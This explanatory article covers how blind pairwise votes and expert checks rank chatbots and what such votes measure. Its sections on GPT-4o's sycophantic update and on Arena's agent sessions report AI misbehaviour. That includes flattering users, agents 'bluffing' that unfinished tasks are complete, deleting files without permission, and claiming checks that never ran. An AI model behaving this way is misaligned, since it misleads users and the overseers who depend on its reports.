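# How user and expert preferences between chatbots are collected, and what they show about model quality

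## What a preference between two chatbots can and cannot measure

A common way to compare chatbots is to show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. A person who compares or scores answers is called a judge, and each judgement of which answer is better is called a pairwise comparison. Public leaderboards rank models using millions of these comparisons. Developers quote the rankings when they announce a new model, and some buyers consult them before choosing one.

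In an invented example, a user who has tested positive for a disease asks two chatbots how likely she is to have it. She tells them that one person in a hundred has the disease, and that the test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. The first chatbot replies with half a page that includes a heading, a small table of the test's properties, a paragraph on why she should ask for a second test and, in bold type, the conclusion that the chance is about 90%. The second explains in two sentences that the chance is about 9%, because out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. The user votes for the first answer, even though the second is correct.

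### What goes into one vote

Her vote shows that she preferred the first answer this time, but not why. She may have believed the 90%, in which case she misjudged correctness. She may have noticed the mistake but judged the answer more useful because it advised her to repeat the test. The second answer left that advice out, and a worried patient could well need it more than a percentage. Presentation may have influenced her, if the table and bold type made the first answer look more careful than it was. Or she may just like long explanations, while her neighbour would have stopped reading after a line, in which case the vote reflects her taste.

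An answer key, an independently established correct answer used to mark responses, would show whether a response is correct but would not settle other questions about its quality. A judge who knows that a famous company built one of the chatbots could also be swayed by its reputation. A blind comparison hides which model wrote which answer, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, a person cannot judge a model by its reputation. Reputation can still influence an endorsement, which is a person's public statement that a model is good or bad, based on their own use of it. An endorsement also usually comes without a rival answer to the same prompt.

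Much of the evidence on what influences votes comes from Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and vote in blind comparisons of chatbots' answers. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before taking its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena counted 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

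Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much accuracy, style, the model and personal taste each contributed to people's choices. A language model scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most. Even so, an answer with a perfect score beat an otherwise identical answer scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Big errors mattered more, and an answer scored 7 beat one scored 3 in 73% of cases. All these win rates are predictions for a person of average tastes who does not reject both answers, from a statistical model that treats a tie as half a vote for each side.

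Users' tastes vary widely. A user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, yet Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer the version without. They also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer, and some of the apparent indifference may come from the automated judge's mistakes on answers that are hard to grade. The perfect answer's win rate also depends on the task, falling from 57% to 54% on the kinds of prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

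Outsiders find usefulness the hardest part of a preference to guess. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but had access to stored facts about the person for only one of them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use those facts where relevant, people preferred the tailored answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. An outsider might have expected the tailored answer to win.

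Presentation is also hard to separate from content. A table that lays five phone contracts side by side is presentation, but it can also be the most useful part of the answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed some 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, and found that more heavily formatted answers tended to win. Formatting may sway people regardless of content, or stronger models may give better answers that are also better structured. The votes fit both explanations, and separating them would take an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed.

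### Reliability and validity

To serve as a measurement, votes must be both reliable and valid. They are reliable if the verdict would be the same when someone asked again, and valid if they measure what the person using them claims they measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how psychologists check tests on people, and explains that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

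Single verdicts are only moderately repeatable. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With only ten people, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but a single verdict of "slightly better" from one person is still weak evidence.

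Some of this inconsistency may come from people who had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect it to a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. He showed that many people, asked the same political question at different times, gave answers that were close to random, because they were answering only because they had been asked. Ghafouri and colleagues do not think all votes on chatbots are like this, since choosing between two concrete answers, one of them plainly better, is easier than stating a view on an abstract policy. The problem is more of a concern when judges have to rate something like political neutrality or emotional support.

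More judges make preference ratings more reliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences in text and audio, ratings of audio answers reached moderate reliability with three or four raters per item. Leaderboards can reduce random error further because they collect many more votes. Suppose that 60% of all users would prefer the wrong answer about the disease. A random sample of 100 votes would usually put the figure between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 votes, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The extra votes give a very precise estimate of what users prefer, but they don't change the correct answer, which is that the patient has a 9% chance of being ill.

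A large sample therefore improves reliability but not validity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for large samples because, as the sample grows, the result converges on what researchers would find if they surveyed the whole population of users. If that population shares a blind spot, a large sample will reproduce it. For example, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that paid online raters flag systematically fewer errors in text that has an assertive tone.

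Judges can be consistent without measuring what the researcher intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive". Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because each judge would give the same verdict again. Inconsistent judges can also bias the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's classification of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The errors leaned in one direction, so adding more raters of the same kind would not have averaged them out.

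Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative." More votes do make it more reliable, but it is representative only if the people who choose to visit and vote resemble the people whose preferences the reader cares about. A hospital or a law firm has little reason to assume they do, and ten times as many votes from the same kind of visitor would not change that.

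Whether votes are valid evidence also depends on the claim they are used to support. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, and its votes are close to direct evidence of that. In its June 2026 post *$100M in eight months*, Arena wrote that votes and conversations from its community allow it to evaluate "real-world AI capabilities". Arena's votes are much like Compar:IA's, but Arena's claim needs a further argument that people tend to prefer the answers of more capable models for reasons connected with their capability.

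### Why collect preferences at all

Votes reflect much besides correctness, but they are useful because many requests have no answer key, such as those for a wedding speech, a gentler version of an angry email or advice on a career change. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one of the reasons for building the site, noting that a definitive right answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks and sometimes unattainable.

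Fixed tests also become less useful over time. They saturate, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, and they leak, meaning that the questions and answers end up in the text used to train new models. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe a recent case in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had become a standard test, and top models scored near 80% on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its results on the test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A visitor who types a new question into Arena avoids the leak, because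 nobody has published the answer in advance. But the question still has no answer key, so the vote measures the visitor's preference rather than correctness.

Satisfaction also matters in itself. People abandon a chatbot that is unbearable to read, even if it is accurate, and a company choosing an assistant for its staff has good reason to find out which one they will use. Developers also use preferences to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate model to predict which answers people will choose, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

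### Satisfaction or persuasion

People who run preference leaderboards tend to treat the user's satisfaction as the final measure of a chatbot. Chiang and colleagues called it "the ultimate end-to-end metric" when they presented Chatbot Arena at a conference. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, likewise argued in a statement that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted that nobody can find out how useful AI is without giving it to "real users". They have a serious argument, because the user knows what she was trying to do, what she already understood and how much time she had. The author of a test knows none of this, and an expert needs a good reason to overrule her. Arena has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, but some of its critics accept part of it. Singh, Nan and colleagues, who documented distortions in Arena's leaderboard,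 grant that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is "done right".

The opposing view is that votes measure persuasiveness. The harshest version comes from Surge AI, a data company that works in the same market as Arena and so has its own interest in the matter. It says voters skim for two seconds, check no facts and click on their favourite. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive an output is to typical users on typical queries. The evidence they cite is weaker than this conclusion, because it concerns developers who tested many private versions of a model and published the best. That practice would inflate a rating whether voters rewarded accuracy or persuasiveness.

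An undated forum post, *what is lmarena actually measuring*, suggests that the best answer to an easy question is usually also the most persuasive one, but that the two can differ on harder questions because fewer judges can tell a right answer from a convincing one. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that scored 1455 on Arena, compared with the 1384 expected from the earlier trend for its release date, but did badly on a separate test of whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions. This evidence is suggestive at best. The post acknowledges that all the leading models of the time were beating the trend, including the more trustworthy ones, and that a change in Arena's methods or a faulty trend line could explain the gap.

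In the estimates from Fradkin and colleagues, badly wrong answers lost heavily, which suggests that voters do not care only about charm. But voters favored perfect answers only slightly over good ones, and 40% of the answers in that data already had a perfect score for accuracy. As models improve, more comparisons will presumably be between two nearly correct answers, where accuracy affects the vote least.

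The disagreement matters most when the judge cannot check the answer. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is the final authority on whether she likes it. The patient with the positive test is also the authority on whether she is satisfied for now, but she may feel differently when she learns that her chance of being ill was never close to 90%. A defender of satisfaction could reasonably reply that her later, better-informed verdict is the one that counts. But then a vote given minutes after reading an answer is an imperfect measure even of satisfaction.

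## Choosing what to ask: comparisons, ratings or observed behaviour

Researchers can learn which chatbot people prefer by asking them or by observing what they do. If they ask, the result depends partly on the choices they offer. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers from chatbots X and Y, and 400 prefer X, 200 prefer Y, 200 call it a tie and 200 say both answers are bad. X's win rate is 40% of all votes, 67% of decided votes, or 60% if each undecided vote counts as half a win for each chatbot. All three figures are correct, but none shows that a fifth of the people rejected both answers.

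### Forced choices, ties and scores

The simplest option is a forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of two answers. Forced choices are quick and need little explanation, but a judge with no preference still has to pick one, and may do so because of an irrelevant detail. Arena met this problem in 2026, when it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two randomly chosen models. Users could skip the vote, but Arena kept only the votes for one side or the other. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from its ratings.

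A small comparison will not have enough votes for that kind of correction, but whoever runs it can still put each model on the left half the time so that the bias helps neither. The votes of judges with no preference will then split roughly evenly and pull the win rate towards 50%. If 30% of judges guess, a model that 70% of the others prefer will win 64% of the votes.

A "tie" button lets those judges say that they have no preference. It also lets everyone avoid hard decisions, so the organizer needs more judges to collect the same number of decided votes. On Arena, "tie" and "both are bad" together made up about 36% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024. The "both are bad" button is useful because a comparison of two wrong answers would otherwise still produce a winner. But using it takes a different kind of judgement, because the judge has to compare the answers with a standard and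 not just with each other.

Numerical ratings always depend on such a standard. The judge scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, so ratings can show how large a difference is and whether an answer is acceptable. They also save work when there are many models, since ten models' answers to one prompt need 10 ratings, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. But one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and what a judge means by a 4 can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* cites research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

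### Rising standards on Arena

With chatbots, the standard seems to have moved the other way. In the same paper, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes that visitors to Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024, to find out why users so often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Some of these complaints are right, because companies do change the model behind a product name. The researchers therefore used only models that stay the same: dated versions that the developer publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models that anyone can download. They followed the votes on each pair over time.

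A simple formula can describe when a voter clicks "both are bad". If she perceives the two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold *r*, she clicks that option when max(*a*, *b*) < *r*. Such votes can become more common even if the two models don't change, because voters raise their threshold, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because the answers get worse, for example when people ask harder questions.

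The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Models improved quickly over this period, and a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all models, visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

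The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes that picked a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The estimated change was 0.00 points a month. Over those seven months the true change was probably no more than 2 points in either direction, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months. This may mean little, because few people were voting then and they were comparing a small set of early models, but the evidence that comparisons are stable is strong only for 2024.

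The early visitors may have been enthusiasts and the later ones harder to please, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked at how each voter's own votes changed over time. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. Where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and could easily be off by a point. Voters were identified by network address, so some may be households or offices. Each month, a new visitor's first vote on a given pair also became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad", which suggests that people brought higher standards from elsewhere.

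Harder questions explain little of the rise in "both are bad" votes. When the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of prompts, the rise only fell from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy questions in English. "Both are bad" votes also rose by 1.16 points for models whose answers kept a stable length, which is evidence against developers having changed how they ran supposedly fixed models. Changes to Arena's website don't account for the rise either, because it continued in the periods between them. The public data leave out the text of the prompts, so nobody could check whether people judged answers to identical questions more harshly over time. Changing voters are the most likely explanation, but the votes don't show whether people demanded more or just read more carefully. The data end in August 2024.

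The drift affected almost every model, so it can be corrected for. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured how fast "both are bad" votes were rising on pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards only three did.

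If a company's staff found 80% of a chatbot's answers acceptable in January and 72% in July, the chatbot may have got worse, or the staff may have got used to better ones. The company could find out which by saving some of the January answers and asking the same people to rate them again in July. If acceptance of the old answers also falls by 8 points, the staff's standards have changed and the chatbot probably has not. An absolute rating therefore needs a date, and ratings from different periods are comparable only if something fixed links them. The simplest way to find out whether the July version is better than the January one is to show July's judges answers from both side by side.

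The company may still care about the lower figure. If its staff now need more from a chatbot, 72% is the right measure of how satisfied they are, and correcting it would hide a real problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting both a current measure and one that holds the standard fixed. They also suggest that judges in every comparison have to pick one answer and separately say whether each is acceptable. This takes a little longer, but the choices can still be used for ranking if the judges' standards change.

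### Thumbs, split tests and a flattering chatbot

The easiest way to collect feedback inside a product is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The buttons capture reactions during real use, but users have no other answer to compare, and the company hears only from those who click. A split test, also called an A/B test, gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the version. Split tests need a live product with many users, and they cover only the outcomes the company chooses to record. The outcomes OpenAI records include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

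OpenAI used both methods in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version was far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

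During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used several reward signals to score GPT-4o's answers. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal would have rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. This is the company's own early diagnosis, from the week after it withdrew the update, and it says only that the ratings likely contributed.

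Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the split test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The split test was poorly suited to catching the fault because, if users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will learn to flatter and will then do well in a test that counts those ratings.

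By the Sunday after the release, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. So users can notice flattery, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small group did not reveal it. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also promised to block future releases over problems that testers notice, even when the split test looks good.

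### Switching, staying and paying

One way to measure longer-term satisfaction is to see whether people come back, switch to a rival or pay. This evidence has an advantage over a click because people give up time or money, but people also weigh price as well as quality. In November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put the median cost of a coding task at $33.11 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that moves its work to Gemini may still think that Claude writes better code. Other people stay with a chatbot because their employer pays for it, it holds their old conversations or they have never tried another.

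Heavy use can even be a sign that a model works poorly. Arena calculated what agents cost in practice and found that some models with low list prices were expensive to use, partly because users needed more turns to get a result they were happy with. A company that counted messages would have interpreted those extra turns as a sign that users liked the model.

Loyalty to a particular model is also hard to interpret. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. The protests are good evidence that GPT-4o mattered to these users and that, for them, GPT-5 was not simply an improvement. Some may have lost a way of working that they had adapted to the old model. Others may have missed its manner, which is part of the product for people who use a chatbot for personal advice.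 OpenAI had acknowledged a few months earlier that many people used ChatGPT this way.

The protests don't show that GPT-4o gave more accurate answers or reasoned better. They don't show which model most users preferred either, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to protest. The protesters also knew which model they were defending, so their loyalty may have been partly to its name or their history with it. A blind comparison of the two models on the protesters' own prompts could have tested whether they preferred GPT-4o's answers.

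### Scoring recorded agent sessions

All these methods work less well when the user cannot see most of what she is judging. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, writing files and running commands, before presenting the result. In one week in 2026, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in its Agent Mode, averaging about 16 such actions each. A user who asks for a website will look at it but will probably not read the commands that produced it.

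It is possible to keep pairwise comparisons anyway. *Computer Agent Arena* presents a platform on which people judge agents head to head as they operate a computer. Arena chose a different method for its agent ranking, which began in June 2026. Each session goes to one randomly chosen model, and the user does not learn which one, even after giving feedback. Arena then scores the recorded session on four signals:

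- Task completion is how often users confirm that the task is done.
- Praise versus complaint compares the positive and negative remarks that users make while they work.
- Steerability measures how well the model does what the user wants, with a heavier penalty when she has to correct it repeatedly.
- Bash reliability is how rarely the model makes mistakes when it types commands to the computer.

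For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average across all models, with every model weighted equally. If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models was 62%, its score would be +8 points. The overall ranking averages the four signals. Random assignment matters because people left to choose would probably give their hardest tasks to the model they trusted most, and that model might then fail more often than a weaker one. However, if a reply is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model partway through, which makes it less clear which model was responsible for the result.

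A user's approval of a finished task is an absolute judgement, so it could change as users' standards rise. This effect should largely cancel out when Arena compares models over the same weeks, but scores from June and November are still not comparable. Arena warns that adding a strong model raises the average and so lowers every other model's score.

The definition of a signal can also determine which models score well. Steerability originally measured only whether a model fixed its mistake after a correction, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to succeed, while one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed this in September 2026 and now scores every reply that it can judge. The signal for commands had a similar flaw, as it measured how fast a model recovered from an error and gave no credit for avoiding one. When Arena corrected it in October, many models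 moved in the ranking. On 22 November Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking for coding by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 8 points ahead of it on task completion. A buyer who cares mainly about finished work would learn more from that signal than from the average, although a gap of 8 points may be too small to be meaningful.

A harder problem is that an agent can mislead the user whose approval it needs. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a task undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent will confirm that the task is done, and the agent's score will go up. The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, counts three kinds of failure in the recorded sessions: actions that the user did not ask for or permit, claims about the user that contradict the evidence, and false reports that a task is complete. The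 first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. According to Arena, newer generations of models did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

Arena prefers real sessions partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It made this argument when it announced new funding on the day the index appeared, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). But there are too many sessions for people to read them all, and Arena already uses an automated judge to decide which commands failed. Automated judging introduces its own bias. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models chose their own answers 70% more often than people did.

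Real sessions also give every model different tasks. For a ranking of agents' safety in December 2026, Arena replayed the same 735 dangerous requests to 15 models that anyone can download, and other models scored the results. The requests came from real conversations, but the agents worked in an isolated environment with no user to reply to them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reports that the agents carried out about 15% of the requests on average. In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before refusing, so a user who read only the last message would have seen just the refusal.

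## Collecting blind votes from the public and turning them into a ranking

Arena's best-known ranking, which covers everyday text chat, is based on blind votes. On 22 November 2026, it listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Two Google models led the ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Whether that seven-point gap is meaningful depends on how Arena collected the votes and converted them into points.

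### From prompt to recorded vote

Suppose the patient with the positive test takes her question to Arena. She types it in her own words, and the site shows her answers from two models side by side without telling her which models wrote them. She can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. If she can't decide, she can ask both models a follow-up question before voting. Few people seem to do this. In the first 243,329 votes, which Chiang and colleagues analyzed in 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared two answers to a single question.

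Arena shows a visitor the models' names as soon as she votes. It then draws a new pair, even if she continues the same chat, and ignores any vote she casts after seeing the names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena uses those votes only for research.

Sometimes an answer reveals which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained names such as GPT or Anthropic. Regular visitors may still recognize a model by its writing style.

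Chiang and colleagues also tried to detect visitors who vote carelessly or in bad faith. Their test compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models, and flags the visitor if the votes together are more unusual than chance would explain. To check the test, they picked out by hand 25 visitors who had typed gibberish or repeated "hi" a hundred times, and compared them with 25 ordinary visitors. A strict setting caught 13 of the bad visitors and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight, about a third of the ordinary visitors. They called the method a first step.

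Arena selects some pairs of models more often than others. In 2024 it favoured pairs whose results were still uncertain. In a simulation, this reduced the votes needed to estimate win rates between pairs from 6,800 to 4,400, but the votes needed to estimate overall scores fell only from 17,200 to 16,400. Under the current rules, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), most public models are equally likely to appear, while new and leading ones appear more often. At least one model in every pair is public, but the other may be an unreleased model that a developer is testing privately.

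A model that is often paired with an opponent it happens to do well against would rank too high. Arena corrects for this by weighting the votes, so if it shows one pair twice as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts half as much.

A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score, and Arena usually waits for more. If the votes came in before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough new ones. Arena also won't pause or stop a test of a public model, so a developer cannot pull out when the early votes look bad.

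### Who votes, and who would vote on a paid panel

Anyone can vote on Arena. Its *FAQ* mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The early votes came from about 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

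The prompts are a better guide to what the votes cover than the list of visitors. In November 2026, 3,086,586 votes in Arena's text ranking, a third of the total, concerned software and IT. Some kinds of work hardly appear. Arena may share conversations with developers and researchers and advises visitors to leave out anything sensitive, so a doctor with a patient's notes or a lawyer with a confidential contract has good reason not to use it.

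The organizer of a paid, demographically balanced panel first chooses a population, then recruits people to match it in age, sex, education or other relevant traits, and gives extra weight to the answers of any group that is still underrepresented. This can produce a different winner from a vote on a website. In an invented example, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y. If 80% of a website's voters are young, X wins with 56% of the votes. If only 30% of the population is young, a panel that matches it would give X 46%, and Y would win.

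Panels have weaknesses too. Organizers pay for each judgement, so they collect fewer of them, and 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Paid participants may not care about the answers to their questions, whereas most visitors to Arena presumably have some reason for asking. A panel is also balanced only on the characteristics that the organizer chose. One that matches the country in age and sex could still include no accountants, in which case an accounting firm would get better guidance from fifty of its own staff.

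### Experts who checked the crowd's votes

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes by having experts, all graduate students at Berkeley, judge some of the same answers. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. They judged 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo, then the leading model, and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and did the same for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

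The public agreed with individual experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the comparisons with Llama and 79.4% of those with GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreements between the experts to prompts with no right answer, and most of the remaining gap between the public and the experts to voters missing factual errors.

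These figures overstate how closely the voters' judgments match the experts', because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the comparisons whoever judged them. Against Llama, the public chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree on roughly 75% of comparisons, ignoring ties, but the public and this expert agreed on only 72.8%. For the other three pairings of public and expert, agreement was about 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. In the GPT-3.5 comparisons, the second expert agreed with the public more often than with the first expert.

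So the experts confirmed which model was better, but gave only a little evidence that individual votes carry information. The models they compared were also far apart in quality, so the experiment can't show how well the public judges close ones. By late 2026 the leading models were so close that voters' small mistakes could matter more.

### From votes to rating points

Arena began with Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each game, Elo updates only the two players' ratings, so the order of the games affects the result. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not a fixed version of a chatbot, which stays the same. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates ratings from all the votes at once. Many people still call the results Elo scores, including 凤凰网 in its weekly report on Arena.

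The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor one number for its strength. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. If the ratings are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model would change nothing. For the same reason, a score from one ranking means nothing in another. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1822 points on Arena's web development ranking in late November and 1502 on the text ranking, but this doesn't make it better at building websites than at conversation.

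A computer fits the strengths by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. This is easy with two models. If A wins 60 of 100 decided votes against B, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its lead is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points.

A third model can make the votes inconsistent. Suppose B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes. A should then lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of their comparisons. If A wins only 60 of 100, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. It predicts that A beats B and B beats C 57% of the time each, and that A beats C 63% of the time. Each prediction is slightly wrong, but each model's predicted total wins match its actual total.

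The model can also compare chatbots that have never been paired in a vote. Gemini 4 Carbon has almost certainly never faced StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, an early chatbot in last place, because Arena withdraws old chatbots from its comparisons, but a chain of intermediate opponents connects them. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the votes that Arena publishes with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source program behind the leaderboard.

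### Ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. One solution is to drop them and fit the model only to votes that picked a winner. Another is to count each tie as half a win for each chatbot, which Chiang and colleagues' method allows because a result can take any value between 0 and 1. Other versions of the model estimate a separate probability of a tie.

The way ties are counted can shift a model's lead by more than the differences people argue about. In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, X won 67% of the decided votes, which puts it 120 points ahead. Counting ties as half wins lowers its share to 60% and its lead to 70 points, so a report should say how it counted ties. Under the half-win rule, the formula's 64% for a 100-point lead includes half of the ties, so the stronger model wins outright less than 64% of the time.

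### How many votes a lead needs

If voters compare chatbots A and B directly and there are no ties, a 95% confidence interval for a win rate near 50% extends about 0.98/√*n* on either side of the observed rate, where *n* is the number of votes. To confirm a lead, the interval must exclude 50%, which requires *n* to be at least about 0.96/(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the observed win rate.

| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate | Decided votes needed |
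|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 50.3% | about 116,000 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The figures are minimums because they assume that the sample shows exactly the expected win rate. About half the time, the sample's win rate will be lower, and the interval will then include 50%. An organizer who wants an 80% chance of confirming a real lead needs about twice as many votes, or roughly 2,400 for a lead of 20 points.

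In early September 2026, 凤凰网 listed the top two models on Arena as Claude Fable 5, with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High), with 1505 from 72,099. Those votes came from contests with many opponents, which makes the two models harder to compare because both ratings are uncertain. Confirming a two-point lead would take about 232,000 votes for each model. By the end of November the two had collected another 30,000 votes between them, Fable led by 1504 to 1503, and newer models had overtaken both.

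A user would not notice a two-point lead. If 1,000 people compared the two models and each preferred one, the leader would get about 503 votes and the other 497. Even the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November means the first-place model would win 53.7% of the time. A buyer choosing among these ten models could reasonably ignore the ranking and choose by price.

### What the intervals mean

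Arena gives a margin of error with each score. In the table that 凤凰网 published on 30 November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 ±10 from 4,255 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 1520 ±5 from 28,856. A 95% interval means that if Arena collected its votes again many times, from the same kinds of people with the same kinds of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give.

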